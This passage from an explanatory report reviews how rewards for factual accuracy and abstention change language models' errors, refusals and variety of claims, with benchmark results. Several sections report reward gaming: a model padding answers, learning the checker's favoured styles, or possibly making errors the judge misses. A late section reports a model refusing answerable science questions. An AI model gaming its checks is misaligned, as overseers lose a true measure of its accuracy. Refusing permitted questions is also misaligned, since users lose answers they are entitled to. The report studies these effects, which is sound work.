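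The term αY is meant to keep a model from scoring higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence scores 0.79 on average, while a model that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1. Any α above 1 makes accuracy worthwhile. At α = 2, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still scores 1.

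In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and α = 2, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50 percent. The single 7-billion-parameter run did much better, with 98 percent of questions above the threshold, 94 percent accuracy and an average squared gap of 0.05. For both models, the researchers used a simple classifier to read the confidence from internal activations. They did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words, which is what a user would see.

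### Filtering answers afterwards

Training a model to abstain may be unnecessary if a separate filter can withhold its low-confidence answers at the time of use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by comparing models trained to abstain with models that used such a filter. They adjusted each filter until both systems answered the same share of questions.

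At equal answer rates, TruthRL made fewer errors than a filter on the untrained model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether TruthRL was better at choosing which questions to decline or better at answering. The untrained model had wrongly answered 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL declined, and 84.6 percent of those declined by a filter that samples several answers and withholds them when they disagree in meaning. TruthRL and this filter were about equally good at choosing, so TruthRL's advantage came from having learned to answer more questions correctly.

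They therefore trained models with the right-or-wrong reward, then filtered the answers with a classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of trivia questions. Each row uses the answer rate of the abstaining model. UCPO is a variant that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

| Compared with | Model trained to abstain | Filter on untrained model | Filter after accuracy training |
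|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL was small and came from one model, Qwen3-8B. After TruthRL training, that model answered about 66 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly and 12 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 22 percent. Accuracy training plus a filter gave about 67 percent correct and 11 percent wrong at the same abstention rate. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly ahead on average.

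The filter's main advantage is that a developer can lower its threshold to recover answers it had withheld. A model trained to abstain has to be retrained, and even that may not help. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Yet a smaller change in the reward had cut the share of medical questions Granite answered from almost all to about one in five. Developers therefore can't rely on the abstention reward to set how much of a model's knowledge reaches its users.

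A filter still needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy training often weakened the models' own signals, especially Llama's. Refitting the classifier after training mostly made up for this. But fitting it requires answers already marked right or wrong, so the classifier has the same limits as the answer key. Nobody has tested whether such a classifier would let through a true claim that is in no answer key, like the one about Velin's hymns.

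## Experiments that reward accuracy in long answers

A model writing a biography can leave out the claims it is least sure of and keep the rest, rather than having to either answer in full or abstain. Training for accuracy could therefore, in principle, remove only false claims. How close it comes to that depends on what the reward counts.

### Scoring a long answer

Most of these experiments score an answer claim by claim. "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris" contains two claims, the year, which is wrong (he was born in 1955), and the city, which is right. A second model compares each claim with Wikipedia or web search results. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total. People can also check the claims, but slowly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a professional takes nine minutes to check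 one biography.

Suppose a model writes a brief history of coffee with 20 claims, 16 of them true, and after training writes one with 8 claims, all true. Precision rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the number of true claims falls by half. Removing only the four false claims would also have raised precision to 100 percent, so the two outcomes can be told apart only by counting the true claims.

Some tests combine the number of true claims, S, with precision in a single score. They define recall as S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of true claims a full answer should contain, and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 20, the long history scores 0.80 and the short one 0.57. With K = 8, they score 0.89 and 1.00, so the ranking reverses. K is usually the median number of claims in some collection of answers, which is a poor guide to how much there is to know. Chen and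 colleagues at Meta therefore report S itself.

### Early factuality tuning

Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies for each of several hundred people, scored each biography's precision against Wikipedia, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more precise biography in each pair. For people held out from training, Llama-2-7B's true claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and its false claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0.

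A second version checked claims without Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question 20 times, and rated the claim as more likely to be true if the answers agreed. The number of false claims fell by about as much, to 2.1, but the number of true claims also fell slightly, to 11.3.

Biographies are a narrow task, and Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, asked what happens when a model must also learn to follow general instructions. They started with Llama-2-70B and used the model's own ratings of its answers as the standard preference signal. For questions that call for facts, they added pairs ranked by precision. The claim counts are averages per biography, and the last column shows how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of the model with standard DPO:

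| Training | True claims | False claims | Precision | Preferred on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Standard DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| DPO for precision only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| DPO for both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then DPO for both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Standard DPO made the answers longer, which added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. Training for precision alone removed 11.1 of the false claims but also 4.8 of the true ones. The method in the last row recovers the true claims, partly because its SFT stage used the model's own answers to factual questions in place of human ones. The source of the training text also mattered in a smaller experiment, where Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer biographies written with the help of a search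 system over its own, and its precision fell from 39.1 to 23.5 percent. Although the search-assisted biographies were more accurate, they apparently taught the model to assert things it hadn't learned.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues at Meta moved from fixed pairs to reinforcement learning on the model's fresh answers. Their reward has three terms:

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu B$$

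T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, but adding one to T slightly rewards detail. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while one with fifty claims, all true, scores 0.98.

At the settings Chen and colleagues tried (λ = 0, 0.01 and 0.1), the detail term is too weak to make the long history of coffee outscore the short one on these two terms. The long history scores 0.76 on the first term and the short one 0.89. The detail term adds 0.64λ more to the long history's score than to the short one's, so λ has to exceed about 0.2 for the long history to score higher overall on the two terms.

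They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer more helpful than the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
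| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone increased the number of true claims, probably because its formula includes an added 1. The model with the second-highest count of true claims was the least helpful, because it padded its answers with generalities that were accurate but less relevant. Adding the relevance term reduced the count by about one true claim per answer and made the answers more helpful than the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model.

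### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen and colleagues at Washington used a binary retrieval-augmented reward, an all-or-nothing check for whether an answer contradicts web pages. They took real user prompts that call for facts, stored up to ten web pages for each, and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compare every new answer with the eight most relevant passages.

The reward has no term for detail, and on its own it favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 12 percent chance of containing no errors, and one with 8 claims has a 43 percent chance. An answer with no claims is always free of errors. The KL penalty therefore has to keep answers as detailed as they were before this training. In one comparison, the model could earn rewards with brief, uninformative answers at a penalty strength of β = 0.001, but not at β =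 0.003. The main run with Qwen3-8B nevertheless used 0.001, so the necessary strength seems to vary between models.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B under different kinds of training. The second column averages two sets of long-answer prompts, the third is a test of open-ended chat called AlpacaEval, and the last averages ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and programming:

| Training | Share of claims unsupported | Open-ended chat | Ten general tests |
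|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO for precision | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reward for share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all of the roughly 16 claims removed were therefore false or unsupported. Of these experiments, this one came closest to removing only errors. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved similarly on long answers, from 66.2 to 37.7 percent unsupported, while its general average fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

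The model also learned to abstain on many short questions. When told to guess on one set of them, it was right 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent before. Mathematics and programming scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. This stability was partly by design, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any general test score fell by more than 10 percent.

The reward for overall quality, a language model's rating out of ten, made hallucination worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. The per-claim reward reduced errors almost as much as the binary reward but made chat performance much worse. It appears to have lacked Meta's relevance term, and Meta saw the same kind of decline without that term.

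The all-or-nothing scoring seems to matter as much as the focus on contradictions. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model drifted towards less relevant facts. When the same checker scored answers from 0 to 10, the model learned which writing styles the checker scored highly. An all-or-nothing score for the whole answer gives no partial credit for either tactic.

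### An independent test

The researchers who designed the rewards reported most of these gains themselves. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and Meta's reward, and none fully reproduced its published results. They retrained FLAME at its original size with substitutes for some unreleased parts. Its precision on biographies was 54.2 percent, above the published figure. FLAME was meant to avoid a loss of helpfulness, but a judge preferred the retrained model's answers on general instructions only 37.7 percent of the time, compared with the published 51.2 percent.

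Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods, which did not include the binary reward, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None significantly beat the original model, apart from one small gain and one apparent gain that was an artifact. With Meta's reward, true claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.1 and precision stayed at about 35 percent. This is weak evidence against the reward itself, since the run had a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, but it does show that a run this small can't be relied on to produce the gains.

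FAITH, a method that learns from short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4 percent, but this was an artifact of how little it wrote. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were true.

They also checked the long answers for padding. About two fifths contained claims that were true but irrelevant, and Meta's reward rose with the number of such claims. It is less clear whether training caused the padding. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the untrained model and 4 points for the model trained with Meta's reward. On general factual questions, precision fell by 13 points for the untrained model and 15 for the trained one.

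### Effects on creative writing and general ability

Accuracy can also mean staying faithful to a supplied document, and here single-minded training has a clear cost. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained a judge model to mark passages of a summary or answer that the source doesn't support, then used it to reward Qwen3-4B. A true fact from outside the source counts as an error by this standard. The writing scores come from a separate judge that compares answers:

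| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Against hallucination only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| For writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training against hallucination alone gave the lowest error rate, but it nearly halved the scores for creative writing and general prompts. The summaries quickly became short and cautious. Part of the drop in scores may come from the training data, which in that run contained only summaries and questions about documents.

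HARPO gives an answer one point plus a reward for good writing if the judge finds no unsupported passages. Otherwise, the answer loses points in proportion to the length of the unsupported passages and gets no reward for writing. This gate is meant to keep good writing from offsetting errors, as it can when the rewards for accuracy and writing are averaged.

The order of the training data matters too. Creative prompts fall from 95 percent of the data at the start of training to 5 percent at the end. When the gate was used with a constant mixture, 4.09 percent of summaries had unsupported content, about the same as with averaged rewards. Reversing the order raised that rate to 9.64 percent and the creative writing score to 34.30. HARPO's low error rate therefore depends at least as much on finishing with factual tasks as on the gate.

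All the reported error rates are probably too low. The same judge supplied the reward and scored the answers, and on summaries labelled by people it caught only 61 percent of those with hallucinations. A model could learn to make the kinds of error the judge misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The fall in writing scores is more reliable because a different judge measured it.

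### Methods that leave the weights unchanged

Developers can also reduce hallucination when a model is in use, without retraining it. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa adjusts how the model chooses each token by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the last layer's. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

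Creativity was measured in programming solutions by the share of techniques absent from a set of human solutions, and in stories by the variety of word sequences. Chain of Verification raised these scores for most models, typically by 2 to 8 percent. DoLa lowered them, usually by 1 to 3 percent but by about 8 percent for the smallest model's stories. Retrieval, which was tested only on programming, had no consistent effect. None of the three methods had much effect on the models' ability to meet the stated requirements.

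These changes are small beside the halved scores in HARPO's comparison, although the measures differ. Banerjee and colleagues counted an unusual technique as creative even if the program failed, and they did not measure hallucination in the same runs, so their study can't show how much creativity changes for a given reduction in hallucination. Tian and colleagues provide some data on hallucination for DoLa. Compared with ordinary fine-tuned models, it reduced the number of true claims in three of four tests. With Llama-1 on biographies, false claims fell from 12.2 to 3.8 and true ones from 13.8 to 11.8. Developers can at least switch off a method like DoLa for requests that call for invention.

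### Rare facts

The binary reward with a sufficient KL penalty has done best at removing errors without losing true claims or general ability. Meta's combination of precision and relevance did as well in its designers' tests, but Amatya and colleagues' short run did not reproduce the gain. Both sets of results are based on average counts, which don't show which claims survive. If a biography of Marta Velin replaces a true claim about her hymns with the fact that her district had farms, the number of true claims stays the same.

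The automatic checkers also add bias. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the checker was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Many of the supposed errors that training removes may therefore be true claims for which the search found no evidence. The researchers also found that, for biographies, the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

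The checker used for the binary reward accepts claims that no web page mentions, whether they are true or invented. This could matter a good deal, because *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that errors in long answers are more often unsupported claims than claims that contradict the evidence. The training data also exclude many obscure subjects, because Chen and colleagues at Washington discarded every prompt for which they found fewer than three web pages.

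The tests have a similar gap. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people with Wikipedia pages. Chen and colleagues at Washington tested rarer subjects but report the number of true claims only for biographies. Lin and colleagues give the example of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress. A model trained with standard DPO wrote a detailed biography of her with many errors, while one trained with their method wrote a short one. They don't say how many true details disappeared along with the errors.

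Checking answers against a list of facts drawn up in advance would reveal such losses. *Beyond Precision* scores answers against reference facts weighted by importance, and finds a trade-off between precision and recall in only one of the models tested, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, whose answers are unusually long. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar checklist in training, along with a reward for readability and a penalty for excessive length. Such a list can protect a rare fact only if it includes that fact. A list built from Wikipedia would omit Velin's hymns, and even if they were included, weighting by importance could mean that losing them barely changed the score.

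## How often released models err or decline

Developers rarely publish the rewards they used to train a model, but anyone can ask the released model questions and count its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and that each have a single indisputable answer. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, SimpleQA has 4,326 questions on subjects such as science, history and entertainment.

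If c is the share of questions a model answers correctly and i the share it answers wrongly, its score for "correct given attempted" is c/(c + i). The F-score is the harmonic mean of this figure and c, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + c + i}$$

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) use the same scores. Both count an incomplete answer as "not attempted" if it does not contradict the answer key, so their abstention figures include some partial answers.

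OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini used this test. Kalai and colleagues give the abstention rates as well, and the last three rows of this table follow from the first three:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct given attempted | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24 | 30 |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

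When it attempts a question, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is right almost twice as often, but its F-score is only six points higher. The F-score penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. A guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for gpt-5-thinking-mini means any chance above 15 percent. If the score is instead correct answers minus wrong ones, a guess helps only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. But both models score below zero on that measure, so a model that refused every question would beat them.

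If gpt-5-thinking-mini were just a version of o4-mini that abstained more often, only about 4 percent of the answers it withheld would have been correct, so it would have lost very little knowledge. But the newer model may have had more knowledge to begin with, in which case it withholds more correct answers than the two-point difference suggests.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a harder test with a penalty for errors. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities, the social sciences, science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without a search engine. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not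 how many points they lose for an error.

A second model sorts the answers into four groups. For a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. The fourth group, "not attempted", includes some informative replies. The grader's instructions give the example of a reply that suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, without committing to either. Ginet is the right answer, but the reply gets no more credit than a blank one.

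With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the two main scores are

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate even if it gets few questions wrong overall.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) tied for the highest accuracy in the original results, at 39 percent. Their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 percent of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49 percent. Two Google models differed more sharply in early 2026. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy of 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 55 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*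 reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, and one fewer correct answer.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16 percent right and about 22 percent wrong. Its index of about −6 put it above GPT-5, at about −10, even though GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers. Under the same scoring, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for each error, which would give Haiku about 5 and GPT-5 about 14.

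### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a new version with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or had already been published by the company, added new ones and corrected others. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

In the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent accuracy and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The model therefore answers about 12 percent of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it doesn't get right and gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon is almost level with it. Martindale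 (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, accordingly described Carbon in the headline as the model least likely to hallucinate.

Carbon is more cautious than Fable 5.2 but gives fewer correct answers. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, and the lowest of the three is 64, so Carbon at medium can't score above 64. Because it makes so few errors, its accuracy can be no more than about 66 percent. Per hundred questions, it gives at least 13 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2 at its best, and it is wrong on at most about 4, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. The scores don't show whether Carbon could have given the 13 missing answers but withheld them, or never learned them.

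Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, but Carbon may gain more from these questions in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy on them a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 percent. Carbon gains more if it answers more than about 55 percent of the questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests would change little while the main scoreboards rewarded guessing. This ranking now gives developers at least some reason to train models to abstain.

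Anthropic's 2026 releases moved towards answering more questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the older questions. It was right on 67.2 percent, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Per hundred questions, it gave almost two more correct answers and almost two more wrong ones, which left the index unchanged. Anthropic's own test showed a similar pattern for Mythos 5.1.

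Claude Opus 5 gained more than it lost by answering more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 percent, while its AA-Omniscience score improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8. For both to be true, accuracy must have risen by roughly ten points and wrong answers by about three per hundred questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was slightly more cautious than Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis gave it the highest index on the older questions, 44 against Fable 5.1's 43, although its accuracy was at most 65 percent, so it must have been wrong on no more than about 22 percent of questions, compared with 24 percent for Fable 5.1.

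Among the leading models, those that abstain more tend to give fewer correct answers, but the number of correct answers lost per error avoided varies widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up one correct answer for every 16 errors it avoided. Going back from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5 would lose about one correct answer per error avoided. This may be because a model that guesses wildly loses very few correct answers when it stops, whereas the extra answers from a better-informed model are right about half the time.

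Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to tiny open-weight models. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1 percent on the older questions, and LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 percent on the new ones. Models this small can't store many answers to questions written for experts, so they must be declining nearly all of the questions. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. One explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

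### Subjects and languages

No model led in every subject in the original AA-Omniscience results. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings use the index, so a low score in a subject could come from many errors or from few correct answers and many abstentions, and the rankings don't show which subjects models decline most in.

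All the original questions were in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn against extending the results to other languages and cultures. Tests such as *Chinese SimpleQA* count abstentions separately, but comparing abstention rates on them with those on English tests would be misleading unless the questions were equally hard.

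### Refusing questions that have answers

A model can also decline factual questions because a safety filter flags them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. The model still scored 53 percent, the highest recorded at the time.

The refusals mattered much more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI used an optional feature that passes any question Fable 5 refuses to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy was 93 percent with this fallback. Counting the refusals as failures reduced it to 56 percent and moved the model from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of all the questions.

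The refused questions clearly had answers, and Anthropic was willing to let another of its models answer them, which suggests that most were harmless, although the company may worry more about what a stronger model could add. The refusals were concentrated in a few fields. Counting them as failures lowered the overall score across all of Vals AI's tests only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

The fallback also raises Fable 5's scores for factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Opus 4.8 had handled 9 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. Without the fallback, Fable 5's accuracy of 65 percent could have been up to nine points lower. Someone using Fable 5 without it would get fewer correct answers than the published score suggests, for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence.

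### What comparisons of finished models can't isolate

Released models differ in size, training text, fine-tuning examples and many other ways, and developers usually change several of these at once. Google may have made Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautious through preference training, examples of "I don't know" for it to imitate, or some other change. The model's accuracy and hallucination rate are not enough to determine which.

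How long a model reasons can change its results. Fable 5.2 answered 77 percent of questions correctly at its high effort setting and 79 percent at its maximum, while its wrong answers fell from about 13 to 12 percent. That two-point gain in accuracy is as large as the accuracy difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need copies of the same model from before and after that stage, such as those of Olmo 3. They would also need to count the correct answers each copy withholds when it is allowed to abstain.

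## How varied the claims of released models are

A model can answer every question correctly and still produce the same few claims for every user. To measure how varied its claims are, researchers have to make open-ended requests, collect many answers, and count the different claims in them.

### Splitting answers into claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, made such a count for 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. They chose 30 general topics, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and 125 people and events from 12 countries, such as Sejong the Great and the Soweto uprising. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic, once from memory and once with passages from web pages added to the prompt (retrieval). The 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims, or about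 40 per answer.

Wright and colleagues used a language model to split the answers into claims, three sentences at a time, and then had to decide which claims were the same. Software that compares the general meaning of sentences is poor at this. For example, it gives the claims that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. The researchers therefore used a model trained to recognize logical implication to compare each claim with the six most similar earlier ones, and counted two claims as the same only if each implied the other. In a check of the results, about 14 percent of the claims left out of a group belonged in it. Such errors make a model's output look more varied than it is.

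### Hill–Shannon diversity

A simple count of the groups would give a claim that appears once the same weight as a claim that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure how varied the species in a sample are. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i, the score is

$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy, and its exponential is the equivalent number of equally common claims. Suppose a model's biographies of Marta Velin contain four claims, about her school, the protest, her hymns and her district. If all four are equally common, the score is 4. If the school makes up 85 percent of the claims and the others 5 percent each, the entropy is 0.59 and the score is about 1.8. In that case the model still makes all four claims, but its output is less varied by this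 measure than that of a model that makes only two claims equally often, which scores 2.

The size of the sample also affects the score. Two hundred answers may contain nearly everything a repetitive model would say about a topic, but only part of what a more varied model would say. Comparing the two samples directly would understate the difference between the models. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how complete each sample is. With n claims in total, f₁ groups that contain a single claim and f₂ groups that contain two, the estimate is

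$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1 + 2f_2}$$

The last fraction is usually close to one, so completeness is roughly one minus the share of claims that appear only once. Wright and colleagues removed claims from the more complete samples until the models' samples on each topic were equally complete.

### Newer models, larger models and web search

Scores generally rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o and had the highest average of any model, 2,621. But the first 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19 percent more. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples were much less complete than the models' samples, which makes the web score too low.

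This comparison is about what many people see collectively. Someone who opens one search result gets one author's choice of facts, just as someone who asks a model once gets one answer. The web's advantage is that the next person may open a page by a different author.

Retrieval raised a model's score by about 660 on average, from a baseline of about 940. Scores fell as model size increased. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, scored about 220 points above medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 190 points below medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more of their training text and so make a narrower range of claims when asked about a topic.

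### English accounts and local ones

When the models answered from memory, topics from most countries had similar scores. Retrieval helped some countries much more than others, and the United States, India, Russia, France and China were among those that gained most. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73), so the search engine's results limit how much retrieval can widen a model's range. The researchers ran their searches from the United States and may therefore have found less about some countries.

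Wright and colleagues also tested whether models reflect what people write about a country in its own language. For topics from eight countries, they matched the claims that models made from memory to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, then measured how varied the matched claims were. The claims that matched English articles were significantly more varied for five countries, and neither set was significantly more varied for the other three. Topics from the United States had higher diversity scores than those from every other country.

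All the requests were in English, so the result doesn't show what someone asking in the local language would get. Part of the gap could come from English articles being longer and offering more claims to match. Even so, a person who asks in English seems less likely to get the facts that local writers chose to record.

Language is a coarse way to identify a community. The descendants of Velin's tenants and of their landowner speak the same language, so this test would miss the loss of the tenants' account of the protest.

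### What a high score can hide

Hill–Shannon diversity doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. If a model gives four different years for Velin's birth equally often, those claims score 4, although at most one of them is right. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside factuality. Small models' higher scores may come partly from made-up claims. The benefit of retrieval is harder to explain this way, since models usually make up less when given passages from web pages.

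Newer models also write more. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) describes earlier models as terse and current ones as verbose. Longer answers have room for less obvious facts, and the correction for incomplete samples doesn't remove this effect. A model whose answers once had room only for Velin's school may now mention her hymns in the fifth paragraph. This helps the reader, but it doesn't show that the model has become more willing to state unusual claims.

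The total number of answers works out to one for each of the 200 requests in each setting, so the study measures how much answers vary between requests. A model that follows instructions more closely will adapt its answer more to each request, which can raise its score even if it would answer any single request in almost the same way every time.

Finally, all 27 models had already been fine-tuned for chat or instruction following. Without the base models for comparison, the scores can't show what preference training added or removed. Preference training could narrow the range of claims each new model makes, as later training stages did for Olmo 3, even if larger changes from other sources make each generation more varied than the last.

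### Counting only valid answers

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, address the problem of truth by counting only valid answers. They used GPT-4o to classify 500 questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and it labeled 75 percent as having more than one valid answer.

In one of the study's tests, models had to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a result with at least 200 published proofs. In ten attempts each, the models repeatedly gave only Euclid's classical proof. The count of proofs doesn't fully meet the study's own standard of validity, because the researchers told the judge model to identify each proof's method and ignore whether the proof was correct.

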